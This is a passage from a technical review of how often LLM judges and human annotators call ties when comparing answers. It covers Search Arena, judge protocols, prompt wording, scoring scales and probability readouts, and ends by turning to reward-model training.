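Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, used votes from Search Arena, an offshoot of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web before they answer. In each battle, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous systems, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both bad". The researchers kept the 5,103 battles with only one question and one pair of answers.

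GPT-4.1 received each question with its two answers in random order and was asked to give a short explanation and choose A, B or a tie. It chose a tie in 4.25% of the battles. The visitors had voted for a tie in 20.5% and for "both bad" in another 11.4%.

GPT-4.1 had no "both bad" option, so it is fairer to compare its 4.25% tie rate with the human rate of 20.5%. The gap is about 16 points, the same size as in 2023, but this time people chose ties more often than the model did.

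The prompt probably accounts for some of the difference between GPT-4.1's low tie rate and the visitors' rate. It told GPT-4.1 to call a tie if the two answers cited the same sources and gave "nearly identical information with minor differences", which is a much narrower definition of a tie than a visitor is likely to use. Two search systems will often cite different pages, and then the instruction doesn't apply even if the answers are equally useful. The prompt also told the model to begin by explaining why each answer was correct, which doesn't suit cases where both are bad.

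Unlike GPT-4.1, each visitor had written the question and knew what they wanted. Visitors may also have clicked "tie" to avoid comparing two long answers, whereas GPT-4.1 always had to write a comparison.

### What happened when GPT-4.1 picked a winner anyway

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call it an inversion when the judge prefers one answer and the visitor preferred the other. GPT-4.1 produced 1,102 inversions. The researchers' own automatic method produced 817. It lists the separate facts ("nuggets") a good answer should contain, scores each answer by how many of them it supports, and counts a tie if the two scores are within 0.07 of each other.

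The visitors picked a winner in 3,475 battles. The shares below follow from the counts of agreements and inversions in those battles.

| Judge | Agreed with the visitor | Tie | Preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 2.2% | 31.7% |
| Nugget scores | 53.6% | 22.9% | 23.5% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with visitors more often than the nugget scores did, and also contradicted them more often, because it nearly always picked a winner. When it picked one, it contradicted the visitor 32.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the nugget scores. If it had called as many ties as the nugget method, on battles chosen at random, it would have contradicted visitors only about 870 times. So Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues are right that most of its extra contradictions came from calling fewer ties. However, they set the nugget method's tie rate themselves, by trying several thresholds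 and keeping the one that best fit the battles visitors had called ties.

Most of the few ties that GPT-4.1 chose were in battles that visitors had also left undecided. Its 4.25% comes to about 217 battles. Visitors had picked a winner in only 75 of these, so they must have called the other 142 or so a tie or both bad. GPT-4.1 therefore tied on roughly 9% of the battles that visitors left undecided and on 2% of those they decided. That is a much stronger link than the one between GPT-3.5's two kinds of tie in 2023. But GPT-4.1 still picked a winner in about 91% of the battles where the visitor hadn't.

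### How often people choose a tie

The 20.5% comes from one website and one type of question, and other human tie rates differ considerably. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*) covers pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes for one model or the other. The median tie rate across these pairs was 11.4%, and a tenth of them had rates above 22.9%.

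Ties were more common when the models were evenly matched. Among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decided votes, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Across all pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's lead was −0.575. This is consistent with people choosing ties because the answers are close, but Lee had only a few dozen well-sampled pairs, and only a handful of those were evenly matched.

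The 21.1% is a better benchmark for the 2023 study than the 11.4%. One model wrote all of Bansal and colleagues' answers, so neither side had an advantage on average, while in the typical well-sampled pair of models in Chatbot Arena, the stronger one won about 82% of decided votes. People in the 2023 study still chose a tie on 30.9% of pairs, above the 21.1% benchmark, even though the tie button carried an instruction to use it sparingly.

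It is unclear whether Lee's 11.4% includes "both are bad" votes. (The share of "both bad" votes in Search Arena is also 11.4%, by coincidence.) Adding these votes to the ties in Search Arena raises the human rate from 20.5% to 31.9%, so the choice matters. Researchers handle them differently. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 battles from a Chatbot Arena dataset that records good ties and bad ties separately, and merged the two. Merging them is reasonable for a study of preferences, because the voter picks no winner in either case, but less reasonable for a study of hedging, because a visitor who clicks "both are bad" has given a firm opinion.

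*BayesJudge* reports another apparent human tie rate, 14.69% on SummEval, but it counts equal scores rather than choices of a tie. SummEval's annotators never compared two summaries. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers averaged each person's four scores and recorded a tie if two summaries had the same average. Experts tied on 15.93% of pairs and crowd workers on 13.94%. The paper takes this as a sign that both groups interpreted the tie option similarly, but neither group was offered one. Averaging four whole-number scores gives 17 possible values instead of five, which presumably lowered the tie rate.

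| Human labels | Share "equal" | Where the ties came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, rankings | 30.9% | A button marked "Use Sparingly", with three workers' votes combined |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 20% | Choosing "None" |
| Search Arena | 20.5%, or 31.9% with "both bad" | Votes by the people who asked |
| Chatbot Arena, all well-sampled model pairs | 11.4% (median) | Votes by the people who asked |
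| Chatbot Arena, closely matched model pairs | 21.1% (median) | Votes by the people who asked |
| SummEval | 14.7% | Equal averages of separate ratings |

Most of these rates lie between 10% and a little over 30%. A model that chooses ties in 4% of comparisons has a lower rate than all of them.

### The tie button changes the tie rate

Survey researchers studied the effect of offering a middle option long before anyone asked people to compare chatbots. They usually give half the respondents a question with a middle option, such as "about the same as now", and the other half the same question without it. People choose the middle option much more often when it is offered than they volunteer it when it isn't. Among respondents who pick a side, the split between the two sides tends to change less. Some respondents choose the middle because it is their opinion, and others because they want to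 avoid the effort of forming an opinion.

Those questions were about opinions rather than chatbot answers, but there is little reason to expect website users to behave very differently, so a prominent tie button should attract more ties than a hidden one. The warning on Bansal and colleagues' button presumably reduced the number of ties, but they didn't test the button without it, so we don't know by how much.

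A small model helps to separate the effect of the button from that of the answers. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that an annotator has an impression $z$ of how much better answer B is than answer A, plus some noise, and that the annotator calls a tie when the noisy impression falls between two cutoffs. If the cutoffs are at $-c$ and $c$, then

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(c - z) - \sigma(-c - z),$$

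with the same logistic function $\sigma$ as before. Maia Polo and colleagues let people and models have different cutoffs. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Tie rate | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=2$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide band, $c=0.5$ | 24.5% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Narrow band, $c=0.1$ | 5.0% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The answers change across each row, and the annotator's willingness to call a tie changes down each column. A warning on the tie button or a strict definition of a tie in the prompt would narrow the range of differences that the annotator calls a tie.

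Two very different annotators in the table tie on about 5% of pairs. An annotator with the narrow band who sees no difference ties on 5.0% of pairs and otherwise picks a winner roughly at random. One with the wide band who sees a large difference ties on 4.7% of pairs and picks B in 92% of cases. GPT-4.1's tie rate of 4.25% could mean that it avoids ties even when it finds little difference, or that it often finds large differences where people see small ones. Asking it about the same pairs several times would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that avoids ties but has no preference would keep changing its winner.

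Labels collected without a tie option don't show how often annotators would have chosen a tie. *BayesJudge* proves this with a short argument. Suppose that 60% of people pick A when forced to choose. It might be that nobody would have called a tie, or that half would have and the rest would have split 30% for A and 20% for B, the same ratio. Both cases predict the same forced choices, and so does every tie rate in between. The researchers also simulated annotators who resolve their ties at random, and 1,000 comparisons weren't enough to recover the true tie rate. More comparisons wouldn't have helped, because forced choices don't record which answers were ties.

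### Questions with no agreed answer

Chat models are known for declining to take sides on controversial topics, and this trained caution may also make them call ties. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They assembled about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers. Some are moral dilemmas or political controversies, some are matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and some are unsettled scientific questions, such as whether parallel universes exist.

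Five models from 2023 and 2024 dealt with these questions in several roles. As answerers, they could agree, disagree, or call the question debatable. As pairwise judges, they read two texts written by another copy of the same model, each arguing one side in up to 100 words, and chose the better text or a tie. As pointwise judges, they scored each text separately from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted equal scores as neutral.

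The answerers were mostly neutral on matters of taste, controversies and unsettled questions, but the pairwise judges were not. Radharapu and colleagues report the difference between the two roles in percentage points. Since an answerer can't be neutral more than 100% of the time, the judge can have chosen a tie in at most 100% minus that difference of cases.

| Highest possible rate of chosen ties | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
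|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 21% | 25% | 7% | 4% | 28% |
| Unsettled questions | 8% | 22% | 13% | 5% | 11% |
| Controversies | 16% | 21% | 10% | 4% | 13% |

In all 35 combinations of model and question type, the model was less neutral when comparing two texts than when answering the question itself. The contrast was starkest for Llama 3.1 8B, which called at least 96% of the questions of taste debatable when it answered them but chose a tie on at most 4% when it judged texts about them.

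The models rarely chose a tie on these topics, where they were most cautious. This is good evidence that trained caution about a topic doesn't automatically lead a model to choose a tie between two texts on that topic.

The judges may still have been neutral on the issues themselves, because the prompt asked which text was better in helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. A person with no view on live music can think that one essay about it is better than another, and the judges' explanations suggest that they weighed reasoning and presentation more than the side a text took. But some of their preferences looked like opinions, such as leaning towards saving more lives in moral dilemmas and towards "no" on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

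The answerers' neutrality also depended on the prompt. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt didn't mention a neutral answer, and became neutral when the prompt listed neutrality as an option. Models answering questions seem to respond to a middle option somewhat as survey respondents do. Models acting as pairwise judges also had a middle option, but mostly did not choose it.

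### Score ties were far more common than chosen ties

The pointwise judges in the same experiment produced ties by giving equal scores, as GPT-3.5 did in its 2023 ratings. Equal scores were more common than chosen ties in 34 of the 35 combinations (calculated from the reported differences). The exception was GPT-4o on matters of taste, where the two rates were within about three points of each other.

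The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On questions about which of two hypotheses better explains a short story, it gave the two hypotheses equal scores at least 76% of the time when rating them, but chose a tie at most 24% of the time when comparing them. How much the model appears to hedge therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher looks at its ratings or its comparisons.

The content of the texts could also produce score ties. When the researchers replaced the short essays with just "yes" and "no", GPT-4o had nothing to judge, so it gave both very low scores and its neutrality became extreme.

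### Picking a winner where people disagree

Radharapu and colleagues knew how a group of people had answered some of the questions. They mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer, so a judge that always picked one side would ignore a large minority. They measured how far the judges' verdicts were from the human split using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 (in bits) when they don't overlap. The more consistently a judge took one side, the further its verdicts were from the human split. Pairwise judges were generally more decisive than pointwise ones.

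Part of this result comes from how the measure treats ties. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so a judge that always called a tie would be recorded as splitting 50–50. Against a human split of 60–40, that judge would have a near-ideal divergence of 0.007, while one that always took the majority's side would have a divergence of 0.24.

The people behind the 60–40 split hadn't called a tie. Most of the human labels came from people choosing between two answers, and each of them may have been quite sure. A judge can pick a side, as one of these people would, or call a tie to reflect the division in the group. Which one a developer wants depends on what the label is for. For a reward model that will serve everybody, a confident label on a question that divides people is probably misleading. But a divided group is very weak evidence about whether models choose more ties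 than people because, as *BayesJudge* explains, the forced choices are compatible with any tie rate.

The Search Arena votes avoid this problem because each visitor could call a tie, but only one person voted in each battle. When GPT-4.1 picked a winner and the visitor didn't, another visitor might well have agreed with GPT-4.1.

### Newer models or different protocols?

The direction seen in 2023 doesn't hold for chosen ties. In the only comparison where people and a model judged the same items, GPT-4.1 chose far fewer ties than people did. GPT-5 also chose few ties (3.9% of pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*), and Phi-4 chose almost none in another study, but neither study had people vote on the same pairs.

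These studies cannot establish that models have become more decisive since GPT-3.5, because the protocol changed along with the model. Bansal and colleagues asked twice and counted contradictions as ties. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 once, with the answers in random order, so there were no contradictions to count. If they had asked again with the answers swapped and counted contradictions as ties, contradictions on about 16% of battles would have raised GPT-4.1's tie rate to the visitors' level. Every judge in the JudgeBench and MT-Bench tests of the previous section contradicted itself more often than that. GPT-4.1 is stronger than those judges and might have been more consistent, but a second round could still have reversed the finding that it chooses ties less often than the visitors.

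*Arbiters of Ambivalence* shows that the same model can choose ties far more often under a different protocol. In its debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy read the transcript and named a winner or a tie. Llama 3.1 8B chose a tie on at least 74% of the questions of taste after a debate, up from at most 4% when it compared two short texts.

Models also differ under a fixed protocol. Across all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku called 8–11% of debates a tie, GPT-4o 33–40% and Llama 3.1 8B 62–65%, and these rates depended little on which model had debated. The closest available comparison across generations comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 picked a winner much more often than GPT-3.5 on the same votes. However, their procedure mixes chosen ties with order ties, and both models are now obsolete.

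To separate the two explanations, a study would need to have an old model, a current model and a group of people compare the same pairs in both orders, with the same wording and tie option. None of the studies here did this, and none gave the strongest models of 2026 a tie option on pairs that people had also judged.

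## Experiments that change the protocol, the scale or the instructions

Several researchers have tested how the procedure affects ties by giving one judge the same answers and changing only how they ask. Some also check whether the judge is correct when it picks a winner where it previously called a tie, because choosing at random would also eliminate ties.

### Separate scores or a direct comparison

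The protocol can make a large difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena questions in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 read one answer at a time and scored it with a whole number from 0 to 100, without explanation. In the second, it read both answers, replied A, B or TIE, and rated its own confidence.

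| GPT-5, same 7,000 pairs | Ties | Right when it picked a winner | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

"Right" means that GPT-5 agreed with the dataset's reference score for each answer. Landesberg used these scores as supplied, so any errors in them carry over into the results.

Part of the fall in ties comes from the wording of the comparison prompt, which allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable". The 3.9% therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5 would choose a tie without that restriction. But pressure to choose can't explain why its choices were right more often than those implied by its scores.

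About 4,190 pairs had tied scores, and only about one in eight of these was also a tie in the reference. On the rest, GPT-5's direct comparisons had the 78.5% accuracy mentioned earlier. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Random guessing would have given about 50% regardless of the gap.

Direct comparison closes the score-tie route, but it opens the routes to chosen ties and order ties.

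### What the extra decisions are worth

The last column of the table, recovery, measures how much a developer gains by following the judge. Suppose a developer samples several answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the judge likes best, a method called best-of-n. Recovery compares the average quality of those picks with random picking and with perfect picking:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}.$$

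In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages 0.7425. A judge that finds the best answer half the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other three, would average 0.795. That is a gain of 0.0525 out of a possible 0.1575, so the judge's recovery is one third.

With only two answers, a tie leads to a random pick and gains nothing. If all pairs had the same gap in quality, recovery would be

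$$d\,(2a - 1),$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs that the judge decides and $a$ is the share of those decisions that are right. This gives about 20% for GPT-5's separate scores and 60% for its comparisons, close to the measured figures. A judge that decided as many pairs as the comparisons did, but only as accurately as the scores did, would reach 48%. So roughly 28 of the 40 points come from having fewer ties, and the other 11 or so from better decisions.

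Both measured accuracies are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot. If both protocols were right on all 500, accuracy on the remaining pairs would be about 70% for separate scores and 80% for comparisons, so comparing would still be more accurate.

In Landesberg's main experiment, which was harder, GPT-5 separately scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer was picked, with ties broken at random. Recovery was 21.0%. The pick was the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

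The paper attributes this mostly to GPT-5 using only about 20 different scores, but as noted earlier, that can't fully explain its tie rate. Another of the paper's results suggests that the small number of scores can't explain the low recovery either. With the judge's noise held fixed, reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. Twenty levels would probably have been enough if GPT-5 had spread the four answers over them.

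Five other judges scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts in the same way, and their results help to separate the losses due to ties from those due to errors.

| Judge | Score ties | Right when scores differed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
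| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate when they scored the two answers differently, but Claude tied more than twice as often and recovered over 20 points less. Gemini tied slightly less often than Claude but recovered only half as much, because it was less accurate when it didn't tie.

It's less clear that direct comparison helps when there are more than two answers. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg combined the available comparisons among each prompt's four answers. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. In a stricter test that included all six, comparisons did worse than separate scores. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts.

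The stricter test is small, and something besides the protocol must have differed, since GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% there and only 21.0% in the main experiment. Even so, the conflicting results mean the large gain on pairs may not carry over to best-of-4. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scores in this test, because four answers need four scores or six comparisons. Ten answers would need ten scores or 45 comparisons, and asking in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

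### Breaking score ties without comparing the answers

A collector who wants to keep separate scores can average several for each answer. This breaks most score ties, but in Landesberg's test it raised accuracy by only three points, to 51.4%. The collector can get most of that gain with fewer calls by rescoring only the top two answers, up to three times each, when the first scores leave no clear winner. In a simulation on the same data, this reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

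In a related test on 300 prompts, making the judge think step by step before scoring increased its token use from 6 to 287, and its accuracy fell from 39% to 35%.

Adjusting the scores afterwards can break ties for bad reasons. A formula that converts each score to a new one can't separate identical scores, so Landesberg also tried a statistical adjustment that took the length of each answer into account. This broke ties and raised average recovery by 2.6 points across the five judges. But agreement with the reference about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points, so many of the new decisions must have been wrong. A dataset adjusted this way would contain fewer ties, but a reward model trained on it would learn something about length.

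### Telling the judge what to ignore

Instructions have their largest effect on chosen ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested this with TraceJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer displays citations, source titles or other signs of evidence. Such displays can sway LLM judges even when they add nothing, so developers often tell the judge to ignore them. The researchers wanted to know what else that instruction causes a judge to miss.

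The main test used 100 pairs of answers based on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several facts. One question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers say Coahuila, in Mexico. The plain answer gives both facts needed to reach that conclusion, while the answer with citations leaves one out. Two people labelled all 100 pairs. They preferred the plain answer in 91 and called the other nine ties.

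Each judge compared every pair in both orders under five prompts. The prompts ranged from a plain request for the better answer to an instruction to call a tie whenever the final answers match. The table gives the share of comparisons that each judge called a tie.

| Instruction, in brief | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
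| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks well sourced | 0% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they change the substance | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Judge correctness first, then use completeness of support as a tiebreaker | 1% | 28.5% | 21% |
| Choose a tie if both final answers are correct and the same | 98% | 89% | 85% |

In the bottom row, ties mostly show that the judges followed instructions, since the prompt said to disregard the amount of supporting detail, which was the only real difference between the answers. The row above is more troubling because its prompt allowed completeness of support to break a tie, yet Claude and DeepSeek still called ties on more than a fifth of comparisons. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so not all judges show this side effect. The small open model Gemma 3 12B reacted most strongly to this prompt, with its tie rate rising from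 3% to 57%.

These ties were mostly on pairs that people had not called equal. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had done so on about five of those 42. A random 42 pairs would have included about four human ties. The 33 pairs that DeepSeek called ties also included about five human ties.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as how strict a prompt is overall. On 50 pairs about financial calculations, Claude called no ties under a reworded version of the correctness-first prompt and preferred the more complete answer 91% of the time. When the researchers added a requirement to call a tie if the final answers matched, it did so every time.

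### Three meanings of a chosen tie

The same instructions helped on another group of pairs, in which the answers had the same content and differed only in the display of citations, so "equal" was correct. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a tie in 14.2% of these comparisons and the answer with citations in the other 85.8%. Claude chose a tie in 48.8% and DeepSeek in 52.5%. A strict prompt raised all three tie rates to 100%.

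A second group contained 100 pairs whose reasoning differed slightly in specificity. At least one of the two human annotators called a tie on 96 of them. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the vaguer answer with citations in 50.5% of comparisons, but the mildest warning reduced this to zero for all three commercial judges. The same warning raised the tie rate on the pairs with a clear gap by at most 2.5 percentage points. The stricter prompts therefore had few errors left to correct in these two groups, though they did bring the tie rate on the near-equal pairs closer to the human rate.

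The researchers therefore add a third meaning of a chosen tie to the two described earlier. A tie can be calibrated, if people also hesitate, or a loss of resolution, if they don't, but it is correct when the answers are equivalent. A raw tie rate combines all three, so a prompt that raises it may be making the judge better on some pairs and worse on others.

TraceJudgeBench also compares how often people and models choose ties on the same answers. Under the plain prompt, the three commercial judges chose ties on at most 0.5% of comparisons with a clear gap, where people tied on 9% of pairs. On the near-equal pairs, the judges tied 32% to 70% of the time, again less than people. GPT-4.1 also tied less than people in Search Arena. Under the strictest prompt, the judges tied far more than people on the pairs with a clear gap, so changing the prompt's wording was enough to reverse which group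 chose more ties.

These pairs are limited evidence because the researchers built many of them from templates, and most have labels from only two people. The judges could recognise true equality. Given two identical plain answers, Claude chose a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek in all 400.

### Removing the citations before judging

The researchers' own remedy, TRACE, removes the citation display before the judge compares the answers, so it doesn't rely on the judge to ignore it. In a first call, a model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning and missing support. In a second call, the judge compares the two records.

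On the HotpotQA pairs with a clear gap, TRACE reduced chosen ties to between 0% and 3.5% for all five judges, and the judges preferred the more complete answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons. When two complete answers differed only in citation display, GPT-5.5 still called a tie in all 400 comparisons, Claude in 399 and DeepSeek in 372, so TRACE did not simply force them to choose.

TRACE costs five to six times as much as a single comparison, about $19 to $22 per thousand with GPT-5.5. Its high accuracy may also come largely from the first call, because once a model has written "missing support" in one record, little is left to decide in the second call. That wouldn't matter to a collector who only wants good labels, but it makes the result weak evidence that removing citations restored the judge's resolution. An error in the first call would also carry over unnoticed into the second.

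### Longer scales

The twelve-judge audit described earlier shows that a longer scale reduces score ties, the only kind of tie it can reduce. It is harder to tell whether the finer scores are better.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied scoring bias.) The items included chat answers, summaries, and questions on moral choices, toxic language and sentence similarity. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores are identical and falls if their order or level differs.

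| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Agreement was best on the shortest scale, narrowly ahead of the longest, and worst on 0–10. Scale length doesn't easily explain the 0–10 result, since that scale lies between the other two. The models agreed with each other slightly more on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the people agreed with each other slightly less, so the human scores may be partly responsible.

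All raters could use fractions, so this test differs from adding more whole numbers. Someone scoring from 0 to 5 could give a 4.3 and avoid a tie with a 4. The results therefore provide little evidence about how many ties each scale would produce in a whole-number protocol like the one from 2023. They do suggest that a collector who needs finer scores could allow decimals on a short scale instead of switching to 0–100, provided that the judge uses them.

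The best scale also depended on the task. On MT-Bench, agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570), followed by 0–5 (0.517) and 0–100 (0.470). These figures come from 25 items, so the order could easily change with another sample. For summaries, agreement was highest on 0–5 (0.582), followed by 0–100 (0.567) and 0–10 (0.463).

### Unusual ranges

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge converts a fixed assessment of each answer to the requested scale, so that the choice of numbers doesn't matter. GPT-5-mini scored its own answers to questions from six benchmarks on thirteen ranges, some of them very unusual. The researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 100, so that a 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 became 80, and compared it with the score on the 0–5 scale.

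Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points. If the 0–5 scores were whole numbers, rounding to the nearest one can't explain moves that large. The range from 0.74 to 1.48 had the highest share of these moves, at 24.0%. In tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, an average of 19.9% of scores moved this much, compared with 11.8% in tasks with a correct answer.

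On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with 0–100. If GPT-5-mini used only whole numbers on the 0–5 scale, any answer scored below 5 lost at least 20 points after conversion, so at least 87% of the answers must have received a 5. Two answers picked at random would then tie at least 75% of the time (0.87²). The lower average on 0–100 means that some answers no longer got the maximum score, though GPT-5-mini could still have given most answers the same high score.

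The most extreme result came from a range of 6.2 to 7.2, where 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% for the equally wide range of 6.0 to 7.0. A plausible explanation is that the judge treats 7.0, a round number, as the top score. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, a 7.0 is only 80% of the way up, so an answer that gets full marks on other scales would lose 20 points. An awkward upper limit isn't always harmful, since only 14.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a range from 2.11 to 2.85.

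A shift from 7.2 to 7.0 adds ties only if answers that would have received different scores now all receive 7.0. People collecting labels still have good reason to avoid such ranges, because they offer no obvious benefit and the scores may not mean the same as on an ordinary scale.

Some of the smaller differences deserve caution. For the same range, 0.74 to 1.48, the paper reports that 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points in one experiment and 13.8% in another, so something besides the range was evidently affecting the scores. Widening this range to end at 15.74 reduced the average share across six benchmarks from 16.0% to 9.6%, a drop of 6.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the 15-point gap between those two experiments.

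### Using the probabilities behind a score

In 2023, G-Eval popularised the expected score, the probability-weighted average described earlier. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues combined it with a 100-point scale, made the probabilities sum to one, and converted the result back to the original scale.

They measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons. A conflict could be a reversal, where the answer with the lower score won the comparison, or a tie in one format and a winner in the other.

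| Judge | Most likely score, five-point scale | G-Eval-style readout | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

The older G-Eval approach achieved most of the improvement, and TrustJudge removed 0.4 to 1.6 points more. These judges are all from 2024, so the exact figures are dated, but the readout works the same way for any model that exposes its probabilities.

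The conflict rate can fall without the decisions becoming more accurate. A pair counts as a conflict whenever its two scores tie but the comparison has a winner. Breaking these ties with a coin toss would give the same winner as the comparison half the time, and so remove half of these conflicts. If 16% of pairs were of this kind, random tie-breaking alone would lower the conflict rate by eight percentage points, about as much as TrustJudge did for Llama 3.1 70B.

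Wang and colleagues' accuracy test is more informative, but its results are modest. They checked whether TrustJudge's score or the ordinary score was closer to a human-verified score. GPT-4o's TrustJudge score was closer 50.3% of the time on the five-point scale, which is no better than even, and 55.6% of the time on the 100-point scale. GPT-4o's 72% accuracy on tied pairs, described earlier, is still stronger evidence that expected scores break ties correctly.

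Expected scores close only the score-tie route, but they are cheap, since they need no extra calls if the provider reveals the probabilities.

### Using the probabilities behind a comparison

TrustJudge applies a similar method to order ties. It asks for a comparison in both orders, but adds up the probabilities of each outcome instead of counting the two verdicts. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities to the two answers about the tides:

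| | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The verdicts are A and then B, so the swap rule records "equal", while TrustJudge records a win for A. TrustJudge records a tie only if "tie" has the largest sum.

On pairs with known labels, the method raised GPT-4o's share of exactly correct verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 72.1% to 78.9%. Llama 3.1 70B gained only about one point. A tie always counts as wrong when the correct label is a winner, so replacing ties with random picks would also have improved the score on those pairs. The gains show that the method is useful when a collector needs a winner, but not that it picks the right one most of the time.

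Wang and colleagues put more weight on another result, a drop in contradictory verdicts such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. For GPT-4o, adding up the probabilities cut the share of four-answer sets with contradictions from 11.7% to 2.8%. Most of the contradictions involved ties, so having fewer ties would reduce them almost automatically.

Such a pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A person might call a tie whenever two answers differ by less than half a point. If A is 0.4 points better than B, and B is 0.4 points better than C, that person will call both pairs ties but prefer A to C, because A is 0.8 points better. Removing the ties makes the verdicts look tidier, but it also discards the information that the neighbouring answers were close.

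A judge's token probabilities can overstate how likely an answer is to be better. In a test on 490 pairs, Landesberg found that A was the better answer only 61% of the time when the judge's token probabilities for A averaged 0.98. Asking the judge to state a probability as a number worked better. Stated probabilities between 0.8 and 1 averaged 0.88, and A was better in 76% of those cases. A collector who uses probabilities to turn ties into winners should first test them on labelled pairs.

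Wang and colleagues also let the collector keep some ties by setting a minimum margin below which the label stays "equal". They recommend a small margin above zero. The tie rate then depends on the margin the collector chose, but others can see that margin and change it.

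## What ties do to reward models, win rates and agreement figures

Researchers have to decide how to treat "equal" labels. Their choice affects what a reward model learns, as well as the win rates and agreement figures they report.

### Training without the ties

The standard pairwise loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. Training on this loss pushes the two rewards apart, even if the annotator rated the answers equal and the winner was picked arbitrarily. Developers therefore usually drop ties.

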